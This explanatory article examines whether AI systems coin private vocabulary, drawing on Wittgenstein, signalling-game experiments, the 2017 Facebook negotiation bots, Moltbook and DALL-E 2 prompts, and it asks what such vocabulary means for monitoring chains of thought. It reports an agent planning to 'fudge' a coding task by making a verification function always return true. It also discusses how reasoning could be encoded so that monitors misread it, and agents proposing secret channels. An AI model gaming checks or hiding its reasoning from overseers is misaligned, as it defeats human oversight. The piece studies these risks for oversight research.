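# Novel vocabulary coined by AI systems and what private language means for oversight

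## What would count as an AI system's own language?

AI systems sometimes use words, symbols or shorthand that people did not teach them, and sometimes give familiar words new meanings. Researchers have reported such vocabulary in simple agents rewarded for communicating with one another, in image generators, and in the text that large language models write while they work through a problem. Developers read this reasoning text to find out whether a model is cheating or planning harm, and this form of oversight becomes weaker if the words stop meaning what readers take them to mean. Discussions often borrow the phrase "private language" from philosophy, where it has a much stricter sense than "hard to understand".

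### How language models write, and how developers train them

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, a fixed set of text pieces that includes whole words, parts of words and single characters. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in the set. The system picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) writes this loop as S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>), where S<sub>k</sub> is the sequence after k steps, M is the model, and ⊕ appends the new token.

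Developers settle the token set before training, and the model cannot add to it. A "new word" is therefore either a new sequence of existing tokens or an existing word used in a new way. This still leaves room for many new sequences, since a set of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>15</sup> different sequences of only three tokens. New uses of existing words are harder to spot, because a dictionary check will catch an unknown string but miss an ordinary word with a changed meaning.

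Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text is called the chain of thought, and the record of it from one run is called a reasoning trace. Writing out the steps helps because a single pass through the model can do only a limited amount of computation, and later passes can build on the results already written down.

A model first learns from a very large body of human text. Developers then train it further, using methods that include supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to reproduce example texts, including their wording. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different behaviours, and those that earn reward become more likely. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards only the checked result, such as a correct answer, regardless of how the model worded its reasoning.

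Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put the difference in symbols. Let x be the prompt, z the chain of thought and y the correct answer. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for any other, so training raises

π(y | x) = Σ<sub>z</sub> π(y | x, z) · π(z | x),

the model's total probability of reaching the right answer by any chain of thought. The sum runs over every possible z, and no term in it favours readable ones. A lucid paragraph and a string of fragments have equal value if they lead to the right answer equally often. A supervised example, by contrast, contains a particular z, and the model pays a penalty for giving that wording a low probability.

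There is still a reason to expect readable reasoning, at least at first. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, points out that a model's early habits come from human text. The most useful chains of thought are then likely to be in human language too, and *CoT Monitoring* concludes that training may well reinforce them. This argument is about where the model starts, and the reward itself does nothing to keep its reasoning readable.

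Language drift is a shift in a model's wording, grammar or word meanings away from ordinary human use during training. It is called semantic drift when a familiar word keeps its form but changes its meaning. Sullivan and Koller do not count it as language drift when a model learns to repeat one token endlessly because a flawed reward favours it. They are unsure whether to count models that switch between languages mid-reasoning, since bilingual people do the same.

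A monitor is a person or program that reads a model's reasoning or actions to find misconduct. In one case from *CoT Monitoring*, a monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-4o caught an agent during training. The agent had written that it could "fudge" a coding task by making a verification function always return true. The monitor caught this only because the agent wrote its plan in words the monitor could interpret.

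Legibility is how well a reader, human or machine, can follow a reasoning trace. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict or detect a model's behaviour from that trace. A clear trace may still omit the fact a monitor needs, and a monitor that has learned a model's jargon may be able to detect its behaviour from a trace that other readers can't follow.

### From an odd word to a language

"The model has its own language" can describe anything from one peculiar noun to a complete system of grammar. It helps to separate five degrees, in rough order of distance from ordinary usage:

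- A familiar word in a new sense. OpenAI reported in 2026 that "watchers" had come to refer more often, over the training of its o3 model, to oversight from outside the scenario in the task.
- A newly formed word. A comment under the forum post *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti Scheming* shows o3 using "autop-run" for something like a test harness, a program that runs checks on code.
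- Clipped shorthand. "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", for "Only owners can merge", is a specimen of "Claudish", a nickname for the style of the Claude models made by the company Anthropic.
- Text that no reader can follow. Sullivan and Koller reproduce lines that the evaluation organisation METR found in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, among them "But forging above" and "Ear illusions."
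- A full language with its own grammar. The clearest recent example is human. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts how deaf children at a newly expanded school in Nicaragua turned a set of home-made sign systems into a language with hierarchical structure within two cohorts.

The order is not a path of development. Unreadable text is further from English than shorthand is, but that does not make it closer to being a language.

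It is often unclear from a single trace whether a model is using words in a new way. Sullivan and Koller trained a small model with outcome-based reward on school mathematics problems, and one of its solutions conflated the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. They treat this as a shift in what the words refer to, but it could equally be an ordinary mistake. To tell a new sense from a mistake, a reader needs to see the same departure in other traces, in similar circumstances.

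The word "language" plainly fits the Nicaraguan case. A new sense, a coinage or a clipped style is better described as vocabulary or jargon, because the grammar and most of the words are still English. The boundary is not sharp. In *Philosophical Investigations*, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953, §18) compared language to an old city and asked how many houses it takes before a town begins to be a town. He described the symbols of chemistry and of the calculus as suburbs of that city, and the description also fits engineers' shorthand.

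Unreadable text is hard to classify, and Wittgenstein describes a similar case (§207). He imagines people who go about ordinary activities while making speech-like sounds. Visitors find no regular connection between the sounds and the actions, yet gagging one of these people throws that person's actions into confusion. He concludes that there is "not enough regularity for us to call it 'language'". The same test can apply to a model. If deleting garbled passages makes the model worse at its task, then the passages contribute to its performance, but they would count as a language only if their use also followed a pattern that somebody could learn.

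Some agents start with no human words and develop signals that acquire shared meaning because the agents earn reward for success in a joint task. Researchers call these signals emergent communication. Since the signals did not drift from English, the question becomes how much structure they have.

### Wittgenstein's argument about private language

The term "private language" comes from an argument that begins at §243 of Wittgenstein's *Investigations*. He first imagines people who speak only to themselves, talking through whatever they do. An explorer who listened to them might translate their talk and could then predict their actions, because he would hear them making resolutions. Wittgenstein sees no difficulty in this case, and a monitor reading a chain of thought is in much the same position as the explorer.

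He then turns to a different kind of language, whose words refer to the speaker's immediate private sensations, which only the speaker can know. Another person cannot understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Private Language* stresses that this definition excludes personal codes. A diary in cipher may baffle every reader, but it "could in principle be deciphered".

Wittgenstein tests the idea by imagining a diary (§258). Someone wants to record each return of a certain sensation and writes the sign "S" on every day it occurs. The diarist cannot define "S" in shared words, since the sensation is supposed to be private, and instead tries to fix the connection by concentrating on the sensation while writing the sign. This defines "S" only if it settles what will count as using the sign correctly later, and nothing available to the diarist settles that. On any later day the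 only guide is the impression that this is S again, and then "whatever is going to seem right to me is right". Without a difference between seeming right and being right, there is no correct use, so "S" has no meaning even for the diarist.

The problem with "S" is whether the original ceremony ever established anything for the diarist to remember. Many readers have taken this as a point about bad memory, but the Stanford entry rejects that reading, since people's memory of public words is fallible too and public language survives.

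The next step in the text (§270) bears most directly on AI. Suppose the diarist discovers that whenever "S" seems the right thing to write, a manometer shows a rise in blood pressure. The sign is now useful, since the diarist can report rising blood pressure without the instrument. But anyone can check the report, so "S" has gained a public meaning. It no longer matters whether the inner sensation was "really" the same each time. Wittgenstein makes a similar point with a community in which everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into another's box (§293). If the word has a use among these people, the contents of the boxes play no part in it, and the boxes might even be empty.

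Philosophers dispute nearly all of this. Saul Kripke's 1982 book turned the argument into a sceptical problem about meaning in general, with community agreement as the answer. Hymers (2025), in *Wittgenstein on Private Language, Sensation and Perception*, denies that Wittgenstein was trying to refute the possibility of a private sensation-language. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, a critical paper, separates logically private languages, which others could not learn even in principle, from contingently private ones, which others merely have not learned. It objects that a defender of logically private language can fairly ask why the difference between being right and seeming right should exist only where other people could learn the words.

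The odd vocabulary of AI systems is only contingently private, so most of this dispute can stay open. If "autop-run" turns up in many traces, usually just before the model runs some tests, a reader can guess what it means, predict where it will appear next, and find out if the guess was wrong. The tests provide an independent check, as the manometer does. The reasoning is also about public things, such as code, numbers and playing cards. In *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, Doug Belshaw quotes a passage of dense symbols that an Anthropic model produced over a card game, and suspects it is compression more than language. Some parts are easy to guess. For example, "K♣→t2" looks like a note about moving the king of clubs. Much of the rest is harder, but a reader with more traces and the state of the game could try to work it out.

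A model with its own vocabulary also resembles the Robinson Crusoe of the philosophical literature, who is isolated from birth and invents signs for his own purposes. According to the Stanford entry, the private language argument does not rule him out, because he lives in a world independent of his impressions and can attach signs to things in it. This will be less convincing to those who think language needs an actual community. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, a 2026 paper on a pair of agents with an opaque code, argues that the pair is itself a community and that success at the task provides the public standard. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) makes nearly the same case. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* gives a reasonable account of signals between agents but is less helpful on a single model's notes to itself.

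### Is the meaning in the text at all?

All of this assumes that a reader who follows the words also understands what they do for the model. Levy and colleagues challenge that assumption with a thought experiment in which someone solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the solver can read the board and add one word. A sensible solver would write down intermediate results, perhaps in abbreviations or apparent gibberish that only the solver would understand in the next interval. An onlooker could easily misread the board. On this view, a chain of thought stores the state of a computation, and its resemblance to an English explanation may be incidental.

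Their worked example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program could compute each number from the earlier ones and write them all down. Another program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead, adding 10 to each number when it writes and subtracting 10 when it reads. It would work just as well, but anyone who took its numbers at face value would be wrong. Similarly, a model might use "I need to reconsider this approach" as a code for something unrelated to reconsidering. The record may also be incomplete, since a third program could compute two Catalan numbers at a time and write down only the second.

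The objection is a good reason not to take words at face value, in fluent English as much as in gibberish, but it does not show that the text is private in Wittgenstein's strict sense. Anyone who compares enough of the shifted numbers with the right answers can discover the rule of subtracting 10. The whiteboard solver, unlike the diarist with the sign "S", also has a standard of correctness, because a misread note leads to a wrong solution. Levy and colleagues observe that only the tokens persist from one pass of the model to the next. Any meaning a word has in later computation must therefore act through the visible token, which a researcher can change to see the effect. The model's internal states, unlike the beetle in the box, are also open to inspection, since a researcher can record them and an identical copy of the model will process the same text in the same way.

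*Asymmetric Communication*, a 2026 paper that applies Wittgenstein to language models, locates meaning in shared practices. One could instead hold that meaning belongs to the internal states, whatever regularities an observer finds, but a monitor doesn't need to settle the question. It needs to know what a word predicts about the model's next steps, and it can learn this by observation if the model uses the word consistently enough. The more serious limits are practical. If a model uses a code only once, in one long trace, a reader has almost nothing to compare. And breaking a code after a month doesn't help a monitor that has to decide within seconds.

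Levy and colleagues leave open how far real models depart from the ordinary meanings of their words, which is an empirical question. They acknowledge that training on so much human text may make models more likely to use words in their usual senses, since an elaborate code would take extra computation and go against the patterns the models learned first.

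## What happens when agents must invent their own signals?

The simplest way to study invented vocabulary is emergent communication, where agents start with no human words and their symbols can gain meaning only through use. Other experiments start with agents that already write English and measure how far training for reward moves them away from it, which is closer to how today's language models develop.

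### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in his 1969 book *Convention* to explain how signals could acquire meaning without an earlier language for agreeing on it. The smallest version has two states, two signals and two actions. Suppose the weather is either rain or sun, with equal probability. A sender sees the weather and sends signal A or signal B. A receiver sees only the signal and either takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. Both players win if the receiver takes the umbrella when it rains or leaves it at home when it's sunny.

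A sender strategy picks a signal for rain and a signal for sun, so there are four possible sender strategies. A receiver strategy picks an action for A and an action for B, so there are also four of those, which makes sixteen pairs. In twelve pairs, the sender always sends the same signal or the receiver always takes the same action, and the players win half the time. In the other four, the signal depends on the weather and the action depends on the signal. Two of these are perfect codes, which always win. In the other two, the receiver reads the signals the wrong way round and the players always lose. The average win rate over all sixteen pairs is one half, the same as blind guessing.

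The perfect codes are "A means rain, B means sun" and its reverse, and the game gives no reason to prefer either. A little algebra shows how learners can settle on one anyway. Let p and q be the probabilities that the sender sends A in rain and in sun, and let r and t be the probabilities that the receiver takes the umbrella after A and after B. Then

probability of winning = ½ + ½(p − q)(r − t).

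Here p − q measures how much the signal depends on the weather, and r − t measures how much the umbrella depends on the signal. If both are zero, neither player gains by changing alone. But if the sender happens to send A slightly more often in rain, the receiver does better by taking the umbrella after A, and the sender then gains by using A for rain more consistently. A chance bias in the other direction leads to the opposite code, so two identical pairs of learners can end up with different codes.

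An outsider who knows the rules of the game cannot predict which code the agents will settle on, but can learn it by watching a few rounds while also seeing the weather. The code is therefore private only in the contingent sense.

### Codes with parts

With more states there are many more perfect codes, and most of them have no internal structure. In a compositional code, parts of a message stand for parts of the meaning, as "red" and "square" do in "red square". For example, four colours, four shapes and four styles combine to make 64 objects, and three-symbol messages with four choices for each symbol make 64 messages. There are about 10<sup>89</sup> ways to pair the messages with the objects one to one. Only 82,944 of these use each position in the message for a different attribute and each symbol in that position for a different value. Training doesn't pick codes at random, so the ratio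 is not a probability, but it shows that a reward for being understood leaves the choice of structure almost entirely open.

In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017), agents developed a code that did have parts. The agents move around a simulated two-dimensional world with coloured landmarks. Each has a private goal that specifies an action (go to a place, look at it, or do nothing), a location, and the agent that should act. Often that is another agent, which cannot see the goal. At every moment an agent may emit one of 20 symbols or stay silent, and all the agents share the reward. Each agent views the world at its own random rotation, so a symbol for "left" or "top" would be useless, and the agents have to pick out landmarks by features such as colour.

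Separate symbols emerged for actions, landmark colours and agents. A typical message, in the researchers' English labels, was "red agent, green, look at". Average reward rose from −0.92 without communication to −0.39 with it. The agents' physical environment also shaped the code. With two agents, the symbol for "go to" usually came first, because the listener could start moving before it heard the destination. If a world had only one landmark or one kind of action, no symbol for it formed, because the context already made it clear.

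Mordatch and Abbeel had encouraged this outcome in several ways. They trained the agents on many different worlds at once, and they think the simplest worlds produced basic symbols that the agents then recombined in the harder ones. They also added a reward for using popular symbols. If the agents have used symbol k a total of n<sub>k</sub> times out of n, the formula gives it the probability

p(c<sub>k</sub>) = n<sub>k</sub> / (α + n − 1),

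where α is a constant, and the agents earn the logarithm of that probability each time they use the symbol. Rare symbols cost more than common ones, so synonyms die out. A smaller fixed limit on the vocabulary had worked badly, because training got stuck with several concepts sharing a symbol. All the agents also ran the same network, which probably made agreement easier than it would be between agents with separate training histories.

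Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested how much such structure depends on these restrictions. They used the 64 objects described above. An answering agent sees one object, and a questioning agent has to report two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. Each agent sends one symbol per round for two rounds. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, which were new combinations of familiar values. The agents reached 100% on the training objects in every version, but their codes differed greatly between versions.

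When both agents had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions. It gave each object its own pair of symbols, so it had no established pairs for new objects, and success on those was 25.6%. Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to three symbols for questions and twelve for answers, enough for one symbol per attribute and one per value. Instead, the questioner named the whole task in the first round, and the answerer used its two symbols jointly to pick out one of the sixteen possible pairs of values, so the second symbol had no meaning apart from the first. Success on new objects rose only to 38.5%.

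In the last version, the answering agent had four symbols and lost its memory between rounds. It could no longer tell whether a question was the first or the second, so each question symbol had to mean the same thing in both rounds. A compositional code appeared, in which the questioning agent used Y to ask for shape and X to ask for colour, and the answer 1 to X always meant blue. Success on new objects reached 74.4%. Most of the remaining errors were wrong answers to correct questions.

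These figures are uncertain because each percentage comes from a small test set, a fifth of the 64 objects, or about 13. The final version also changed both memory and vocabulary size, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Memory may well be more important, since four symbols over two rounds still allow sixteen answers, enough for another arbitrary codebook. The broader finding, that agents can communicate perfectly in a code with no useful parts, doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

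### Frequent meanings, long messages

In human languages, common words tend to be short, a regularity known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite pattern in trained agents. The agents played a variant of Lewis's game with 1,000 inputs. The speaker could send up to 30 symbols, counting the one that ends the message, and the listener had to identify the input. The most common input came up 13% of the time, a thousand times as often as the rarest.

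With an alphabet of 40 symbols, messages of three symbols or fewer could have covered all 1,000 inputs. The agents averaged 29.4 symbols per message, weighted by how often each input occurred. By the same measure, the best possible code averages 2.3 symbols, and the thousand most common English words average 3.7 letters. Even random typing, in which one key ends the word, averaged 21.3. The agents gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages, and the messages repeated the same symbol over and over.

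To find the cause, Chaabouni and colleagues looked at networks before training. Untrained speakers had no preference for long messages. But untrained listeners produced more widely separated internal states for the trained speakers' long messages than for short codes or human words. Long messages were therefore easier to tell apart, and the reward did not penalize length. When the researchers added a penalty for each symbol, the pattern reversed and the average message length fell to 7.2. Fewer runs then succeeded, and when the penalty was too high, the agents failed to develop a working code.

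These agents had no reason to be brief until researchers penalised long messages, although popular accounts often explain odd AI language as machines finding a more efficient way to talk. The listeners were small recurrent networks of a type that language models no longer use, so the tendency towards long messages may not carry over to newer designs. The point about incentives should carry over, since a code becomes short only if the training or design favours short messages.

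### The Facebook negotiation agents

In the best-known story of bots inventing a language, the agents started from English. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Mike Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents at Facebook's AI research laboratory to bargain over books, hats and balls. Both players see the same items, but each has its own hidden values for them, which add up to ten points. They exchange messages, then separately record the deal. If the records conflict, or if the players give up, both score zero.

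Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiation dialogues between people and trained a model to imitate them. The model wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model with its score in practice negotiations. The natural design is to have two copies practise together and update both, but they found that this "led to divergence from human language".

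The paper offers little explanation for this, but the signalling game suggests one. An agent that negotiates with a fixed, English-trained partner has to write something the partner can respond to sensibly. If the partner is also learning, it can adapt to an odd phrase, which then works well enough to earn reward again. English loses its advantage because reward depends only on whether the two agents end up with a good deal.

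To solve this, the researchers updated only one agent and kept its partner fixed as the original model trained to imitate human dialogue. They also made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. In its June 2017 announcement, Facebook described the training on humanlike language as a way to stop the system "developing its own language". Later remedies, such as seeded iterated learning, address the same problem.

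With these measures in place, the agents wrote ordinary English. One opened with the offer "You can have the balls if i can have the hat and book". Their wording still moved somewhat away from human usage, and the score on a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. Few of the people who negotiated with the agents seemed to realise they were dealing with machines. The best agent slightly outscored its human partners, by 4.6 points to 4.2, but reached a deal in only 57% of its dialogues with people, compared with 77% for the agent that only imitated people. Lewis and colleagues attributed the lower rate to hard bargaining, as the agent tended to rephrase the same demand each turn and people walked away.

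The famous gibberish comes from early experiments without these restraints and does not appear in the paper. *The Atlantic* printed an excerpt on 20 June 2017, and Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* reproduced it the same day. In it, an agent called Bob writes lines such as "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. Another, called Alice, replies "balls have zero to me to me to me" and keeps repeating "to me". Alice's next lines are nearly the same, except that "zero" sometimes becomes "a ball".

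Dhruv Batra, who worked on both this study and the one by Kottur and colleagues, suggested at the time that the repetition could carry meaning, with an agent repeating a word five times to ask for five copies of an item. In the *Fortune* article *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, Kahn (2026) interprets "i i can i i i everything else" as a claim to three items, with the rest for the partner. However, the line contains five i's, so this interpretation works only if the first two don't count. Readers can't check it because the printed exchange omits the items on offer and the final deal. A Facebook spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that such conversations sometimes still ended in successful negotiations, but this is weak evidence for a code because the agents might have reached some deals without one.

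The linguist who answered *The Atlantic*'s questions at Language Log was willing to call the system a "language" in the loose sense of "machine language." He thought it was probably not like a human language, though there was too little information to tell. The repetition looks more like the padded messages that Chaabouni and colleagues found than like compression, although the systems and tasks were different.

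The more alarming version of the story took several weeks to develop. Snopes, a fact-checking site, traces its spread to a *Fast Co. Design* article of 14 July, which described the experiment calmly and reported that the researchers had decided to require plain English. The next day, Elon Musk warned American state governors about the dangers of AI. By the end of the month, headlines said Facebook had shut down its bots because they had invented a language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected examples of the coverage, including a British newspaper that asked whether machines were taking over and an Australian channel that declared an "artificial intelligence emergency".

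Mike Lewis told Snopes that there "was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down". The team had stopped some experiments because it wanted bots that could talk to people, and the agents were not using English as people do. The writer of the *Fast Co. Design* article likewise told the fact-checkers at BOOM that the researchers had reprogrammed the bots. The Independent ran a "shut down" story but noted in the text that nobody had acted out of fear. The paper had described both the problem and the solution in June, weeks before the headlines, which also counts against the idea of an emergency.

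### Three kinds of drift from English

"Divergence from human language" covers several changes. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) separated three of them using a picture game. A speaker and a listener see the same two cartoon scenes, but only the speaker knows which is the target, and it must describe that scene so that the listener picks it. Most of the speakers first learned English from captions. Lazaridou and colleagues then trained them with reward in various ways and tested them with both their training listener and people.

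| How the speaker learned | Success with its trained partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, with invented symbols | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Human captions only | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Captions, then reward | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Captions, then reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original wording | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Captions, then reward only for choosing among 20 ready-made captions | 0.83 | 0.86 |

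These figures are for pairs of similar scenes, and a listener who guesses scores 0.50. The invented code worked almost perfectly between the agents that had developed it but was useless to anyone else. Unrestrained reward training made a captioning model score slightly higher with its partner and much lower with people. For the speaker in the last row, reward affected only its choice of caption, so it could not alter its English, and it did well with both its partner and people.

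**Structural drift** is a loss of fluency or grammar. After unrestrained reward training, one speaker described a scene with "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. A separate language model can measure this drift by computing how probable a message is as English. The average log probability fell from about −8.6 for ordinary captions to −442.

**Semantic drift**, in this study, means that the literal meaning of a message no longer fits the picture. In the example, a speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground, apparently using "tree" to mean the ground. As with the dog-grooming solution from Sullivan and Koller's small model, one sentence is not enough to tell whether this is a new sense or a mistake. Lazaridou and colleagues say they saw semantic drift occasionally. They measure it by how probable the message is given the picture, which detects a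 poor fit whether it comes from a new sense or a mistake.

**Pragmatic drift** is the hardest to notice. The message is good English and true of the picture, but the trained listener infers something from it that a person would not. One speaker wrote "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes. People could only guess which scene the speaker was describing, but the trained listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, perhaps a yellow hat or even a difference in pixel brightness.

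They tested whether this could happen without any other drift. The speaker could only choose from captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and accurate. When reward changed only how the speaker chose, the trained partner succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When reward could also change both agents' image-processing networks, the partner rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. Most of the new gap came from the partner's improvement. People lost only four points, which suggests that the agents' private understanding largely added to the ordinary meaning rather than replacing it.

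This result is the most relevant for anybody who reads a model's reasoning, because neither a grammar check nor a fact check would have found anything wrong. Its limit is that the hidden meaning developed between two agents learning together, which is a different situation from a language model writing notes to itself. Sullivan and Koller point out that the early experiments show reward can produce linguistic invention when communication is the goal. Whether it also does so in ordinary reasoning tasks needs separate evidence.

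### Conventions among language models

Large language models start such games with a full vocabulary. They can adapt to one another without further training, because each model receives the conversation so far as input and can pick up usages from it.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had LLM agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents from a population each chose a name from a fixed list and earned points if their choices matched. Each agent had access only to the record of its own recent rounds and had no information that it belonged to a larger group. The population nevertheless settled on a single name. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no initial preference for them, and a minority that kept using a different name could overturn an established choice.

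In the naming game, as in Lewis's game, no name is better than another. But the winning name was less arbitrary than Lewis's model would suggest, because small shared tendencies grew as the agents interacted. The experiment provides little evidence about new vocabulary, because the researchers supplied the list of names and the names referred to nothing beyond the game. It does show that language models can reach a shared convention without central control or changes to the models themselves.

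Vaduguru and colleagues (2026) trained language models to form conventions in conversation. People do this constantly. Two colleagues who first refer to "the spreadsheet with last year's travel costs" will soon call it "the travel sheet". According to Sullivan and Koller, the training used preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely, to make communication between an agent and a person efficient. Sullivan and Koller conclude that this method cannot produce arbitrary drift. The human partner has to follow each new shorthand, much as the fixed English speaker did in the Facebook study, and a phrase that only the model understands would not make communication more efficient.

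### GibberLink and Moltbook

Two popular stories from 2025 and 2026 seemed to show AI agents adopting a language of their own outside the laboratory. The first was GibberLink, a demonstration that two developers built at a hackathon in February 2025. In a widely shared video, two voice assistants discuss a hotel booking by telephone. When they find out that both are AI systems, they switch from English to electronic chirps.

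The agents did not invent the signal. Their developers had instructed them to switch to chirps if the other party was also an AI, and the chirps came from ggwave, an existing open-source program that encodes text as sound. Anyone with the same program could decode the messages. GibberLink replaced speech with encoded sound but kept the same vocabulary. A person listening to the call could not follow it, which may be a fair objection to using GibberLink, but decoding the sound would be enough to make the messages understandable.

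Moltbook is a discussion site much like Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post. In early 2026 some of its agents appeared to be asking for encrypted channels, and news sites reported that one had called on others to invent a secret language. Kahn looked into the story with Batra and found the evidence poor. A researcher had traced the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. It was also unclear how many of the genuine posts followed instructions from the agents' owners.

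Kahn attributes the rest to imitation. Language models are trained on a great deal of science fiction about conspiring robots and many online conversations in which people suggest moving to private messages. Their training data probably also includes coverage of the Facebook study, which Batra called "an echo of an echo of an echo". The posts that caused the alarm only proposed a secret language and were written in plain English, so journalists could quote them.

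Kahn also argues that the Facebook agents drifted because they were learning from reward, whereas the models behind Moltbook were finished products whose internal settings no longer changed. This rules out the process that produced the exchange between Bob and Alice, but not shared conventions altogether, since the agents in the naming game formed one with fixed settings too. Kahn notes that a post becomes part of the input of every agent that reads and answers it, and a new term could spread the same way, as jargon does in teams of Claude agents. To show that this had happened on Moltbook, someone would have to find an expression that many agents used consistently, in a sense their owners had not supplied, and show that it helped predict what the agents did next.

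Kahn is more concerned about future agents that keep learning from reward while they work together. If they earned reward only for joint success, and nothing tied their messages to human usage, the conditions would be much like those Facebook's researchers created when they updated both negotiators at once.

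## Did image generators have a hidden vocabulary?

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 generated pictures from written prompts. It was bad at spelling, and when a prompt called for writing inside the picture, the result was often gibberish. Daras and Dimakis (2022) reported in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that some of this gibberish also worked as a prompt. They argued that it was therefore not random, and that the model seemed to have its own vocabulary. Unlike the agents in signalling games, DALL-E 2 had no partner and earned no reward for being understood, so such a vocabulary would need a different explanation.

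### Gibberish as a prompt

Daras and Dimakis asked an image generator for pictures likely to contain text on a known subject, then used that text as a new prompt. For example, they requested "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles" and read two of the strings in the resulting picture as "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais". Prompting with "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetable dishes, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds. They suggested that the farmers may have been talking about birds that interfered with their vegetables.

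Repeating the experiment yielded the string "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which produced images of bugs and pests when used as a prompt. A generated picture of two whales talking about food contained something like "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", and that string produced images of seafood.

The prompt "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" combined two of the strings, and some of the resulting pictures showed birds eating bugs. This is weaker evidence of a language than it seems, because the English word "eating" supplied the relation and birds commonly eat insects. Swapping the two strings would have been a harder test, since a picture of bugs eating birds is unlikely to appear by default.

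The reported consistency varied between strings. The "Contarra" string produced bugs or pests in about half the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. Daras and Dimakis called "Apoploe vesrreaitais" much more robust but gave no percentage. When they asked for it in different artistic styles, it sometimes produced flying insects, and they described the constant element as "something that flies". Many other strings produced unrelated pictures. Daras and Dimakis needed a lot of experimentation to find good strings, and they didn't report how many failed.

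Other researchers soon objected. Benjamin Hilton tried the strings in other contexts. In one test, described in Vice's *Image Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand*, adding "3D render" to a prompt associated with bugs gave sea creatures and rocks. A word such as "beetle" should still produce beetles when the style changes, so the prompt's link to bugs looks more like a loose association than a word's meaning. Hilton's best guess was that the apparent vocabulary came from random chance, or perhaps from "Apoploe vesrreaitais" resembling the Latin name of a species.

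In a thread of 31 May, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach (2022) made a different objection. He accepted that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds but called the link to the text inside pictures "spurious". He wrote that DALL-E 2 pieced together letters and parts of letters without consistent spelling and produced different "secret words" every time. If he was right, the farmers' subtitles were just a source of random strings, some of which happened to work as prompts.

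Daras and Dimakis acknowledge the inconsistency in their paper, but argue that even a few working strings are a problem for security and interpretability because they mean the system can behave unpredictably under rare conditions. That is a good reason to study the strings, but it doesn't make them a vocabulary. On their web page, Daras and Dimakis go further and write of "the DALLE-2 language".

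### How an unknown string becomes a picture

There is a simpler explanation that needs no secret language. It has four steps:

1. A text encoder, the part of the system that processes the prompt, splits the string into tokens, so an unknown string becomes several fragments.
2. The encoder looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Training has shaped these numbers, so a fragment that often occurred in the names of birds can carry an association with birds.
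3. The encoder combines the embeddings into a representation of the whole prompt.
4. The image model starts from random noise and removes it gradually, guided by that representation. If most of the fragments favour one subject, that subject tends to appear. If they favour different subjects, the picture may mix them or change with the starting noise.

None of these steps rejects a meaningless prompt, so the system always produces a picture of something.

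The bird string fits this account well. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, points out that Apodidae and Ploceidae are the Latin names of two bird families. "Apoploe" begins with the opening letters of both names, "apo" and "plo", and Millière suggests that these shared fragments account for at least part of the effect. DALL-E 2 used an encoder called CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, and Daras and Dimakis had conjectured that CLIP's representation of the string lay close to that of "bird". The shared fragments would explain why, but this is still a conjecture because outsiders could not inspect DALL-E 2's code, as The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* noted.

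Millière tested the idea by building new words from fragments with known associations. One of them, "uccoisegeljaros", combines parts of the word for "birds" in four languages:

| Language | Word for "birds" | Part used |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | uccelli | ucc |
| French | oiseaux | oise |
| German | Vögel | gel |
| Spanish | pájaros | jaros |

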